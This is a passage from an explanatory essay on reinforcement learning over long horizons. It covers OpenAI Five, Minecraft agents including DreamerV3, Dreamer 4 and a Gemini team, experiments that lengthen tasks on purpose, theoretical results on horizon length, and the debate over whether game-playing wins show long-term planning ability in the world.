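OpenAI's Greg Brockman replied, according to Packt Hub, that the learning curves had not levelled off, and he was right. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. Its horizon was still 14 minutes, so the horizon had probably not held it back before. OpenAI credited the improvement to eight times as much training computation, though it had also doubled the size of the system's memory after the August defeats.

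Early versions of OpenAI Five looked for large fights, and either won in under 20 minutes or lost slowly if the enemy avoided fighting. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind.

A few days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. That win rate includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, sometimes before play had begun. OpenAI Five won about 99.0% of the games that people finished.

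The public games tested exploitability better than AlphaStar's anonymous matches did, because players knew they were facing OpenAI Five and could try again. But they had only four days to find a weakness, and nobody trained an attacker against OpenAI Five, as researchers did against KataGo.

### Did long games require a hierarchy?

Before OpenAI Five, many researchers thought that long tasks would need hierarchical RL, in which an upper level of the policy chooses a sub-goal or a routine lasting many steps and a lower level carries it out. If each routine lasted ten seconds, a game of 20,000 steps would shrink to about 270 upper-level decisions, making exploration and credit assignment easier.

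OpenAI shared this view when it began the project but later changed its mind. In its 2018 announcement, it argued that researchers had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring. It measured the horizon as a half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its value. OpenAI Five's half-life had risen to five minutes, compared with at most half a second in the original PPO paper. The program also gave up gold to group together and attack towers, which OpenAI took as a sign that it was pursuing long-term rewards. By April 2019, OpenAI had concluded that scale was what had been missing.

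Irpan (2018), an RL researcher, wrote that he was most surprised by OpenAI Five's ability to handle a long horizon, because he had expected that to require more than PPO. He raised his estimate of how much AI progress depends on hardware rather than software from 50% to 60%. The writer gwern listed techniques the system did not use, including tree search, hierarchical RL and imitation, but called its sample efficiency horrible and its time horizons "absurdly short".

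OpenAI showed that Dota 2 does not require a hierarchy, but it never trained a hierarchical agent under the same conditions, so a hierarchy might still learn faster. In robot experiments by Park and colleagues, splitting the policy into two levels did help. OpenAI's shaped rewards also gave the agent a series of sub-goals, from gold to towers to barracks, which a hierarchical learner would otherwise have to discover. The agent trained only on wins and losses is the best answer to this objection, but it stopped far short of professional play.

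The amount of practice required is a separate problem. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical outside a simulator, but pointed out that it had used the same system to train a controller for a robotic hand in simulation and then run it on a physical robot. Recht objected that designers keep games constrained and simple so that people enjoy them, which removes much of the unpredictability of real work. More narrowly, Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work in any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that researchers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

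## Minecraft: long chains of sub-goals, with and without reinforcement learning

OpenAI Five's shaped rewards guided its heroes from collecting gold to destroying towers and then barracks, but a Dota 2 team can win in many ways. Minecraft's sub-goals have a stricter order. Players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, dig up materials and make tools. They can't get many items until they have made an earlier one, as in the key-to-door task but with many more prerequisites.

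DeepMind has approached Minecraft in three ways. DreamerV3 learned by reinforcement learning (RL) from scratch, with a reward for each new item. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of human players and followed a written list of sub-goals. Both found diamonds in fewer than 1% of their attempts. In October 2026, four Gemini agents finished the whole game by writing programs, but they did no RL during the run.

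### Twelve steps to a diamond

The standard test is to get a diamond, starting with nothing. The player has to obtain 12 items:

1. A log, from a tree
2. Planks, from logs
3. Sticks, from planks
4. A crafting table, from planks
5. A wooden pickaxe, from planks and sticks
6. Cobblestone, which only a pickaxe can dig
7. A stone pickaxe, from three cobblestones and some sticks
8. Iron ore, which needs a stone pickaxe
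9. A furnace, from eight cobblestones
10. An iron ingot, from iron ore in the furnace
11. An iron pickaxe, from three ingots and two sticks
12. A diamond, which lies deep underground and needs an iron pickaxe

Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 per second.

MineRL, a series of competitions on this task, rewarded programs the first time they obtained each item. The reward doubled from one item to the next, except that the diamond's was four times the previous item's (*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020)). The organisers also supplied recordings of human play. Even so, no team found a diamond in 2019, and the best one got as far as the second-to-last item (*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021)). *Distilling Reinforcement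 Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) divided the task further, training a separate agent for each item and rewarding it for every copy it needed, instead of only the first.

An experiment on another Minecraft task suggests why such help matters. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), an agent had to find a target in a row of four rooms, with lava and walls in the way. It made no progress when it practised only on the four rooms, but it learned the task after starting with one room and working up to four.

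The second experiment, at OpenAI, covered 107 items. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, named an item and rewarded the agent for obtaining it. When they chose the items at random, the agent learned to get only 17 of them more than 5% of the time. Most of its practice went to items that it could not yet make. The team then measured progress on each item as

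progress = |p_fast − p_slow|

where p_fast is a recent average of the success rate and p_slow is a smoother average that lags behind it. Items with a large difference came up more often, so practice shifted to whatever the agent was just learning or starting to forget. With this curriculum and a bonus for items the agent could not yet reliably obtain, it learned 82. The team showed only one run per method, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics chips and results varied little between runs.

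### DreamerV3: practice in imagined sequences

DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds without human data or a curriculum, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It consists of three neural networks:

- The world model turns what the player sees into a compact state. For any action, it predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end.
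- The critic is the value function.
- The actor is the policy.

The agent plays the game, stores what happened and trains the world model on it. It then picks a stored situation, and the actor plays on from there inside the world model for 16 steps. The actor and critic learn from these imagined sequences, each of which covers 0.8 seconds of play at 20 steps per second.

The critic's estimate stands in for everything later. The return for each imagined step is

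R(t) = r(t) + γ × c(t) × [(1 − λ) × v(t) + λ × R(t+1)]

and at the last step R is simply v. Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, λ is 0.95, and c is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise. AlphaStar's value function learned from much the same kind of mixture, though from real games and without discounting. Suppose an imagined sequence brings no reward but ends with the player facing a tree, and the critic rates that situation higher than the starting point. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led there.

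MuZero also learned a model of its games, but it searched with that model before every move. DreamerV3 uses its model only for training, and its actor picks each action directly during play.

The set-up made the diamond task easier in several ways. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave the details in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper:

- The agent received +1 the first time it obtained each of the 12 items in an episode. It also gained or lost 0.01 for each heart of health.
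- Blocks broke faster than in the normal game, where a player may have to hold a button for hundreds of steps. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random can hardly do that. Even if it kept the button pressed with 99% probability at each step, it would last 200 steps only 13% of the time.
- The agent crafted an item with a single action, instead of moving materials around in a menu.
- It saw a count of everything it was carrying, and the largest number of each item it had held so far. It therefore did not need to remember which milestones it had reached.

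Each run lasted 100 million steps, about 58 days of play, and took nine days on one graphics chip. All ten runs found at least one diamond, but by the end of training only 0.4% of episodes produced one. An episode ended when the player died or after 30 minutes. The average score was 9.1 out of roughly 12, compared with 7.1 for the best of three model-free algorithms, none of which found a diamond.

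### A long chain with a short horizon

DreamerV3's discount factor was 0.997, the value MuZero used for Atari, which gave it a discount horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds in Minecraft. A reward one minute away counts for 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth. The diamond therefore has practically no influence on DreamerV3's choice to chop down its first tree. The agent goes after the log because it earns a point, and then it goes after the planks.

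The agent must still do some parts of the task without immediate reward. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but only the first piece of ore earns a reward. Likewise, a furnace takes eight cobblestones, but only the first is rewarded. The agent can learn from the critic's estimates that the extra copies are worth collecting, because the next reward may be only seconds away.

The last step, finding a diamond, is harder because it can take minutes of digging without any reward. Over five minutes, discounting shrinks the reward to about a hundred-millionth of its value, which may be part of the reason diamonds stayed so rare. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) offers another explanation, that the world model's recurrent memory does not hold information for long enough. Hafner and colleagues did not tune the discount factor or any other setting for Minecraft because the runs took too long, so it is hard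 to choose between the two explanations.

DreamerV3 is good evidence that RL can learn a chain of dependent steps from scratch, in a world that changes every episode, with the same settings it used on more than 150 other tasks. Part of its success comes from learning that doesn't depend on reward. In ablations on 14 tasks, DreamerV3 relied mostly on training its world model to reconstruct what it observed, which works just as well during long stretches without reward. But people had already worked out which 12 items lead to a diamond and assigned a reward to each. Rewarding only the diamond would be a much harder test of learning from a delayed reward.

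### Dreamer 4: recorded play and a written list

Dreamer 4 never touched the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from paid contractors. They did so in three phases:

1. A much larger world model learned to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
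2. The agent learned to copy the contractors' actions and to predict rewards.
3. The agent practised by RL inside the world model, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. AlphaStar's training had a similar penalty.

Dreamer 4 also had a harder interface than DreamerV3. It received only the screen image as input, used a mouse and keyboard, and crafted items through the game's menus.

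Hafner and colleagues divided the work into 20 small tasks, such as mining a log, placing a crafting table or using a stone pickaxe, each with its own reward for success. At test time, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 instructions that specified each task and how many times to do it, starting with mining 10 logs, making 20 planks, and making and placing a crafting table. The agent therefore never had to work out the order itself.

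They tested it in 1,000 episodes of up to an hour, each in a new world. They also tested two versions that had only imitated the contractors, one with the list and one without. The table gives the share of episodes in which each version obtained each item.

| Item | Imitation, no list | Imitation with the list | Dreamer 4 (list and RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 91.6% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
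| Sticks | 90.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Crafting table | 90.6% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 77.4% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 22.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 28.0% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The list made the largest difference. The imitation agent made an iron pickaxe in 1 of 1,000 episodes without it and in 169 with it. RL raised that to 290 and produced the only diamonds, seven in total. RL did almost nothing for the early items, which the agent already got nearly every time, and helped most toward the end of the chain.

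RL also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to 13.3, counting only the episodes that produced one. This matters in a chain of sub-goals because any failure ends the attempt and the probabilities of success at each step multiply. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each of 12 steps completes all of them only 28% of the time.

Dreamer 4 is evidence that RL can improve skills within a long task, even without practice in the real game, but not that RL can plan the task, since people wrote the plan. The world model could not have covered the whole task in any case, because its context held only the last 9.6 seconds of play and it sometimes tracked the inventory incorrectly. Hafner and colleagues list discovering sub-goals automatically as future work.

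OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, imitated 270,000 hours of web video of human play, then did 194,000 hours of RL in the game, and made diamond pickaxes as well as diamonds. DreamerV3 used no human data and only about 1,400 hours of play, but its version of the game had faster block breaking and one-step crafting, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

### Four Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

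In Scientific American, the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who worked on the OpenAI curriculum study, named killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final challenge, as a bigger target than diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) is DeepMind's own account of how its agents did this. The researchers put four copies of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on the language model Gemini 4 Argon, in a new world and told them in one paragraph to defeat the dragon.

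The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs, for example to walk to a spot and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. An open-source library called Mineflayer carried out each program and returned a text report of what had happened, and the agent then wrote the next one. The agents did not see the screen or press keys. They talked through the game's chat and kept shared notes.

Diamonds were an early step in this task. The team had diamonds, iron tools and a portal to the Nether within two hours. The Nether is an underworld that holds materials the player needs to reach the dragon.

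| Time into the run | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | Lit the portal to the Nether |
| About 5 h 30 min | Had 15 ender pearls, which drop from monsters called Endermen |
| 10 h 46 min | Calculated the position of the underground stronghold, within 43 metres |
| 13 h 17 min | Opened the portal to the End, where the dragon lives |
| About 21 h | Worked out that ten crystals kept healing the dragon |
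| 27 h 14 min | Killed the dragon |

The agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. They died 605 times, and the dragon caused 69 of those deaths. The game was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.

Two community projects had reported dragon kills shortly before. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world and Peaceful difficulty. Faldor and colleagues believe theirs was the first team of AI agents to finish the game without tools that people had made for it, apart from the standard library.

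### Where the Gemini agents' ability came from

Much of it came from pretraining. Faldor and colleagues write that the model knew a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, so it did not have to discover that iron comes after stone. DreamerV3 spent much of its 58 days of play learning such things. But this knowledge was not always enough. Experienced players know that the crystals heal the dragon, but the agents fought it for more than seven hours before one of them pointed this out.

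Writing programs shortened the task, since each agent wrote only about 700 of them over a run of about 2 million game steps, or one for every 3,000 steps or so. This is similar to hierarchical RL, with a language model choosing the sub-goals and code carrying them out. The agents wrote the code themselves, but Mineflayer supplied the basic actions and planned their walking routes. It also gave them the locations of blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, which no human player can see. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as DeepMind's SIMA 2 does, remains much harder.

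RL played no part in the run itself. The agents received no rewards, and the model did not change between the first program and the last. RL may well have helped make Gemini a good programmer, but the paper does not describe the model's training, so the run cannot show how much RL contributed.

The agents improved by writing down what they learned. In the Nether, a flying monster's fireball destroyed some items they had dropped. One agent posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later another posted the cause and a fix. A model-free learner would typically need many such losses before its value estimates shifted. An early warning about a quirk of Mineflayer's crafting led to a small fix that later appeared in 655 of the programs.

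Failure was also less of a setback than in the diamond task. DreamerV3's episodes ended when the player died, and the next one began in a new world with nothing. The Gemini agents respawned in the same world, where they still had their portals, chests and notes. When one of them drowned while carrying all twelve of the eyes needed to open the End portal, it and another agent each sent a teammate the exact location, and the teammate recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare.

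The run is therefore weak evidence about learning from delayed reward, because the only measure of success came after 27 hours and was not used for learning. It is better evidence that a model with broad knowledge can keep working toward one goal for more than a day, through many steps that depend on one another. But this was a single run, the team's first, so nobody knows how often the same agents would succeed.

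## Experiments that lengthen the task on purpose

Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Minecraft differ in so many ways that comparing the programs that play them cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the length of the task. A more direct test is to lengthen one task and see how learning changes. Several teams have tried this, though most of their experiments also changed something else.

### Board games for a simulated body

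Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Embedded Planning Problems*, took games that RL could already play and gave the player a body. The DeepMind team built three tasks in a physics simulator:

- In MuJoBan, a ball rolls through a three-dimensional Sokoban maze and pushes boxes by bumping into them.
- In MuJoXO, a robot arm plays tic-tac-toe by touching squares on a board.
- In MuJoGo, the same arm plays Go on a 7-by-7 board against GNU Go, a traditional Go program.

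The agent sends its body a motor command 20 times a second, so one move in the game takes many commands. A MuJoBan level can last 900 commands, compared with at most 120 moves in ordinary Sokoban levels. Trained agents took about 100 commands to play a game of tic-tac-toe, in which an agent makes at most five moves.

The team trained three versions of a model-free agent. The plain agent learned from its sensory input and the game's rewards, though in the board games it also received the current position. A second agent had an expert planner, a program that already played the abstract game well and supplied each next position to aim for. The agent earned an extra reward whenever it reached that position in time, which in MuJoBan meant within 2.5 seconds. A third agent had the same kind of help, but its planner picked legal next positions at random.

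At first the agents solved Sokoban levels by breaking the puzzle's rules, such as by pushing two boxes at once or rubbing against a box to drag it out of a corner. The team then put pegs in the floor so that boxes could move only along the grid. The table shows the share of levels each agent solved after 15 billion steps.

| Agent | One box, with pegs | Four boxes, no pegs | Four boxes, with pegs |
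|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.8% | 62.9% | 9.4% |
| Random planner | 75.2% | 97.7% | 30.2% |
| Expert planner | 100.0% | 95.0% | 54.6% |

The plain agent could evidently steer the ball and push a box to a target, and it had succeeded many times while practicing on easy levels. Mirza and colleagues therefore doubt that exploration was the main obstacle. They think the agent never got beyond greedy play, which is enough for easy levels. Model-free agents solve over 90% of the hardest levels in ordinary Sokoban, so the difficulty seems to come from combining the puzzle with motor control.

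The plain agent needed about a million games to play tic-tac-toe convincingly, and the agent with the expert planner needed about a fifth as many. In Go, the plain agent won about one game in 1,000 and made no progress in billions of steps. With the expert planner, the agent won about 60% of its games after 4 million games of training. AlphaGo Zero needed roughly that many to reach professional level on the full board.

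These are poor results for tasks whose abstract versions are easy, but the extra length is only one possible cause. The agents also had to interpret camera images and control a body. The discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of five seconds, so a reward at the end of a 45-second level was discounted to about 0.0001 of its value at the start. In Go, a beginning agent almost never beat the fixed opponent, so it had almost no wins to learn from, a problem that self-play avoids.

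### A billion steps of recorded robot play

The robot experiments by Park and colleagues removed most of these complications. They trained four standard algorithms on fixed datasets to move cubes with a robot arm, press buttons to solve the puzzle Lights Out, and walk a simulated humanoid through a giant maze. The data came from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or wandered the maze at random, and the algorithms had to learn from it how to reach any given goal.

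The team gave the algorithms exact positions instead of images and dropped goals that were unlike anything in the data. They also checked that the same algorithms, using data from the same scripts, could solve versions with fewer objects. As they increased the data toward a billion steps, performance often levelled off far below 100%. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than the original, took eight days to train. It improved results on some tasks but not on the one with eight cubes, and sometimes made them worse. Changes to learning rates, batch sizes and network designs did not fix the problem either.

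Park and colleagues blame errors that build up during bootstrapping. Suppose a program learns the value of each state in a chain by copying the value of the next state, and each copy is off by 0.01. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total error grows in proportion to the number of copies. If they are random, they partly cancel, and the total typically grows with the square root of that number.

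| Chain | Copies | Error at the start, all one way | Error at the start, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 steps, copying every step | 256 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 steps, copying every step | 4,096 | 40.96 | 0.64 |
| 4,096 steps, copying every 64 steps | 64 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its learning target uses the highest-rated next action, and the highest of several noisy estimates is more often too high than too low. Discounting shrinks old errors at every copy, so the total error cannot exceed one copy's error times the discount horizon. In this example, that limit is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. But discounting also shrinks distant rewards.

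### Shortening the horizon again

If length causes the failure, shortening the chain should repair it. Park and colleagues tried n-step learning, which uses n real rewards before each estimate and so divides the number of copies by n. They also tried splitting the policy into two levels, and they combined the two remedies in a method called SHARSA:

1. One network learns from the recordings which states tend to come n steps later on the way to a given goal.
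2. Another learns which action leads toward such a nearby state.
3. A value function, trained with n-step learning, rates the nearby states as sub-goals.
4. To act, the program samples several sub-goals, picks the one with the highest rating and takes the action that leads toward it.

Each remedy alone helped on a different set of tasks, and methods without a split policy had almost no success with the eight cubes. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks. This is good evidence that the horizon was a large part of the problem, because more data and larger networks had not produced the same progress.

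No method mastered all four tasks, and more data did not always improve the results. The n-step method also uses the recorded actions without correcting them, so it works best when the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches.

A later algorithm, described in *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025), shortens the chain much further by estimating the value of a long route as the product of the values of its two halves. If reaching a goal d steps away has value γ^d, then at γ = 0.99 two halves of 100 steps have values of about 0.37 each, and the whole route has a value of about 0.13. A route of 4,096 steps needs 12 rounds of halving. Errors in the two halves still combine, so the total error may not fall as fast as the number of rounds.

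On tasks of up to 3,000 steps, the algorithm matched n-step learning with the best n for each task, without having to choose n. So far it applies only to reaching a goal state in an environment without randomness.

### Does Q-learning stop at a hundred decisions?

In his essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park doubts that current Q-learning can handle problems with more than about 100 "semantic decision steps", however much data and computing power it has. He counts meaningful choices, not time-steps, so a robot task of 1,000 motor commands may involve far fewer than 100 decisions.

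Park excludes AlphaGo and its successors from this claim because AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero did not use bootstrapping on board games. OpenAI Five used PPO, which learns from fresh games. Fresh games are easy to generate in a simulator, but a robot would need more than several months to collect as many samples as developers use to train a language model with RL. Q-learning could help there because it can reuse old data. Park therefore argues that the game-playing wins provide little evidence about whether the method robots need will scale. He asked readers to send him any examples of one-step Q-learning succeeding on a similar scale.

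QZero is the best answer so far. It learned Go by one-step bootstrapping without discounting, in games far longer than 100 moves, and Liu and Wang reject the belief that biased targets prevent Q-learning from scaling. But QZero also ran into the problem Park describes. In its three failed starts, the training loss stayed low while the network was useless, much as the estimates in the combination lock were consistent with one another but wrong.

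Playing a two-player game may have helped QZero. Its update reverses the sign of the value at every move, so a steady error in favour of the player to move cancels out from one move to the next. In a one-player task, the error would add up. QZero is a counterexample to a limit of 100 decisions, but it doesn't show that Q-learning would work as well on a long robot task.

Park also notes that practitioners almost never set γ above 0.999. Agent57 did use 0.9999 for Skiing, though it learned the game very slowly.

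### Moving every reward to the end

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, lengthened the delay before the reward instead of the chain of actions. They used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Normally, the player earns a reward for each new achievement. They added up the rewards for the technology achievements and gave the total once, at the end of the episode. They ran the experiment with episode limits of 150, 300, 500 and 1,000 steps.

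PPO with a recurrent network, the kind of learner behind OpenAI Five, scored close to random play at every length. The researchers compared it with two methods that use a language model to spread the final reward over earlier events. In their own method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the finished episode and lists the events that explain the result, with a weight for each. A simple program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to the weights, without changing the total.

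In one example, an episode ended with a reward of 4.00, made up of 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2.0 for stone. The program first moved the reward back to those three achievements. It then identified what had made each possible and moved part of the reward to placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe. Collecting wood ended up with the largest share because several later achievements depended on it. The main Crafter runs used only the first round.

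This method and its rival, LaRe, did about equally well at 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps this method scored about twice as much as LaRe. PPO had already failed at 150 steps, so its results show that removing the intermediate rewards was enough to stop it from learning with the practice it had, not that it declined gradually with length. A version of OpenAI Five trained only on wins and losses also used PPO and learned over much longer games, but with far more practice.

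A second game, WordCraft, shows that the number of dependent steps can matter more than the number of time-steps. The player combines items to make new ones and gets a reward only for making a target item. Every method solved the task when it took two combinations. When it took three, PPO did little better than random play and LaRe barely learned, while Corcoll and colleagues' method scored close to a version given the true recipes.

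The language model contributes knowledge from its training that a learner starting from nothing would have to discover, such as the fact that a pickaxe requires wood. In a separate test on recommending films, the method did worse when the researchers hid the film titles from the model. The main experiment is good evidence that credit assignment was holding PPO back, but the method relies on people having already written down how the world works.

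### The price of a longer horizon

All of these experiments changed the task itself. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a test that changed only the horizon. The agent sees a handwritten digit, names it and immediately gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Each digit is unrelated to the last, so looking ahead is useless. The algorithm still shared the credit for each reward among earlier answers, over a horizon h that ranged from 1 to 256.

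The longer horizon adds nothing but noise. If h is 1, each answer gets credit only for its own reward. If h is 100, it also gets credit for about 100 later rewards that it did not affect. According to the researchers' calculation, the noise in each learning update is about

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise that the task itself causes and Π is the noise from misplaced credit. For large h, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the second part, and the agent needs about twice as many samples to average it out. The experiment agreed. The number of digits needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with h, except at the shortest horizons.

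It is much more manageable for the amount of training needed to grow in proportion to the length of the task than to grow exponentially. But this experiment is close to a best case, because the agent gets a reward for every answer and has nothing to explore. The researchers suspect that in richer tasks the real horizon depends on how late the rewards come for whatever the agent is currently learning, and that it can grow during training as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a study of language-model agents, cites the result in support of adjusting the length of training tasks to the agent's ability instead of always using the maximum.

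### What theorists have proved about length

In the worst case, the practice needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose each step offers A actions, an episode lasts T steps, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. There are A^T sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only the one tried, so any algorithm may have to try a large share of them. With 3 actions and 50 steps, that means about 10²⁵ steps of practice.

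Most tasks give the learner more information than this. In a combination lock with 256 states, a learner that remembers which action failed in each state fails at most 256 times before solving it, because each mistake reveals the correct action in one state.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a general result of this kind. They assumed that the rewards in an episode are never negative and add up to at most 1, so that a longer episode doesn't offer more reward. A game that pays 1 for a win and 0 otherwise fits this assumption. Two other theorists had conjectured in 2018 that the number of practice episodes must still grow in proportion to episode length. The 2020 proof shows that it only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. If episodes go from 1,000 steps to a million, the proven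 upper limit on the number of episodes needed rises at most eightfold.

The algorithm in the proof stores the outcome each time it takes a given action in a given state, then reuses these records to simulate how other policies would have done, rather than bootstrapping. That works only if the program can keep a record for every state. The limit also grows with about the fifth power of the number of states, which makes it useless for Go, where there are more possible positions than atoms in the universe. Length alone is therefore not a fundamental barrier, but the proof doesn't provide a practical method for large problems.

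Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a measure that predicts how hard a task is in practice. Their measure comes from a very simple algorithm:

1. At the current step, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the end of the episode. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
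3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move on one step and repeat.

The effective horizon is k + log_A(m), where A is the number of actions, k is the number of steps looked ahead, and m is the number of random endings averaged. It uses the values of k and m that find the best policy with the least practice. With 3 actions, looking one step ahead and averaging 81 random endings gives an effective horizon of 1 + 4 = 5. The practice required is T² × A^(effective horizon), where T is the length of the task, so a 50-step task with these values takes about 600,000 steps of practice.

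If only one exact sequence earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a reward, the effective horizon stays short however long the task is. This holds even if the rewards all arrive at the end, because random play to the end still shows which first action leads to a higher total. By this measure, a late reward makes a task hard only if random play gives no sign of which action was better.

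Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 short tasks from Atari and other benchmarks, after listing every possible state of each task. In about two thirds of the tasks, a program would play perfectly if it always picked the action that gives the best results when all later moves are random. Over the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both PPO and DQN solved the task in under 1.5 million steps. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the predicted amount of practice had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amount, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

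The tasks lasted at most 200 steps and involved no randomness, and the measure doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. The measure is also hard to reconcile with the Crafter experiment. Without discounting, moving the rewards to the end should leave the effective horizon unchanged, yet PPO learned almost nothing when they were moved. PPO does not compare the total results of alternative actions as the simple algorithm does, and the noise of a single late reward probably kept it from learning.

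The measure may help explain why Go suited RL better than its length implies. Even random play tends to win more often from a good Go position than from a bad one, and Go programs relied on such random games before neural networks. StarCraft II is probably the opposite, because random commands hardly ever turn an early advantage into a win. An agent that starts from a policy imitating people no longer begins with random moves. When Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the random moves with those of a pre-trained policy on 82 of their tasks, the recalculated effective horizon accurately predicted how much starting from that policy would change the amount of training PPO needed.

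## The dispute over planning outside games

People who disagree about whether DeepMind's wins matter outside games mostly agree about what happened in the games. They part ways over the later steps of an inference that runs roughly like this:

1. DeepMind's programs learned by RL to choose actions that paid off hundreds or thousands of steps later.
2. The same method would work on any task with a clear reward and enough practice.
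3. Long tasks in the world, such as running a company or developing a drug, can supply both.
4. Planning further ahead than people do brings a large advantage in the world, as it does in Go.
5. So RL can produce systems that out-plan people over months or years.

All sides accept premise 1. The best evidence for it comes from Go and Stratego, where programs learned only from the final results of games. Someone who rejects a later premise can conclude only that the game wins are poor evidence that AI can plan for the long term. A system might still be able to do so some other way.

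### Is a clear objective enough?

DeepMind comes close to accepting premise 2 and doubting premise 3. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, written for the lab in August, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) said the lab's earlier work showed that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". They added that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books", and that this led DeepMind to a different question, whether an AI can understand and act in any game world as a person would.

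The results don't support a claim about "any game." AlphaStar had a clear objective, yet it barely learned to play without training on human games. A defender of premise 2 can reply that more training would have fixed this, but unless someone says how much training is enough, no failed experiment can count against the claim. Park's doubt about Q-learning is a more specific version of this worry.

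The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection to premise 2 in 2018. He argued that DeepMind overstated how little AlphaZero started with, because its designers had built in tree search, among other things, instead of having the program learn it. Hassabis still describes AlphaZero as starting with "no prior knowledge other than the rules of the game". Marcus is right that this description leaves out a lot, since much of the strength in Go came from search. But later systems weaken his objection. MuZero searched without being told how the game worked, and DeepNash and QZero trained with no search at all. They all still needed a simulator to practise in and a rule for deciding the winner, both of which the world can supply, according to premise 3.

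Hassabis does not rely on premise 2 alone. He expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to need Gemini's model of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and specialised tools. On this view, the game programs supplied one component, and knowledge of the world has to come from somewhere else.

### DeepMind after the board games

SIMA 2, the DeepMind agent that plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, already follows that recipe in part. DeepMind made it by fine-tuning a small Gemini model, mostly on recorded human play but also on some of Gemini's ordinary training data. The paper *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) says that early agents trained from scratch had largely failed outside the settings they trained in. SIMA 2 can improve by trial and error in a new game, but Gemini has to set the tasks and estimate the rewards, because the games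 don't provide any.

Google DeepMind acknowledged in *SIMA 2* (2025), its announcement of the agent, that the agent struggles with "very long-horizon, complex tasks" and has a short memory, which keeps it fast enough to play in real time. Julian Togelius, a games researcher, called the result interesting and described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He also said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games", so success in one is limited evidence about the other.

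DeepMind's choice of its next game suggests that the lab does not think StarCraft II settled long-range planning. The game, EVE Online, is a space simulation in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. They trade, form alliances and go to war, and the consequences last. Moufarek and Bolton's research goals there include learning new skills without losing old ones, memory that outlasts a model's context window (the text it can take in at once), and planning over "weeks, months, or even years".

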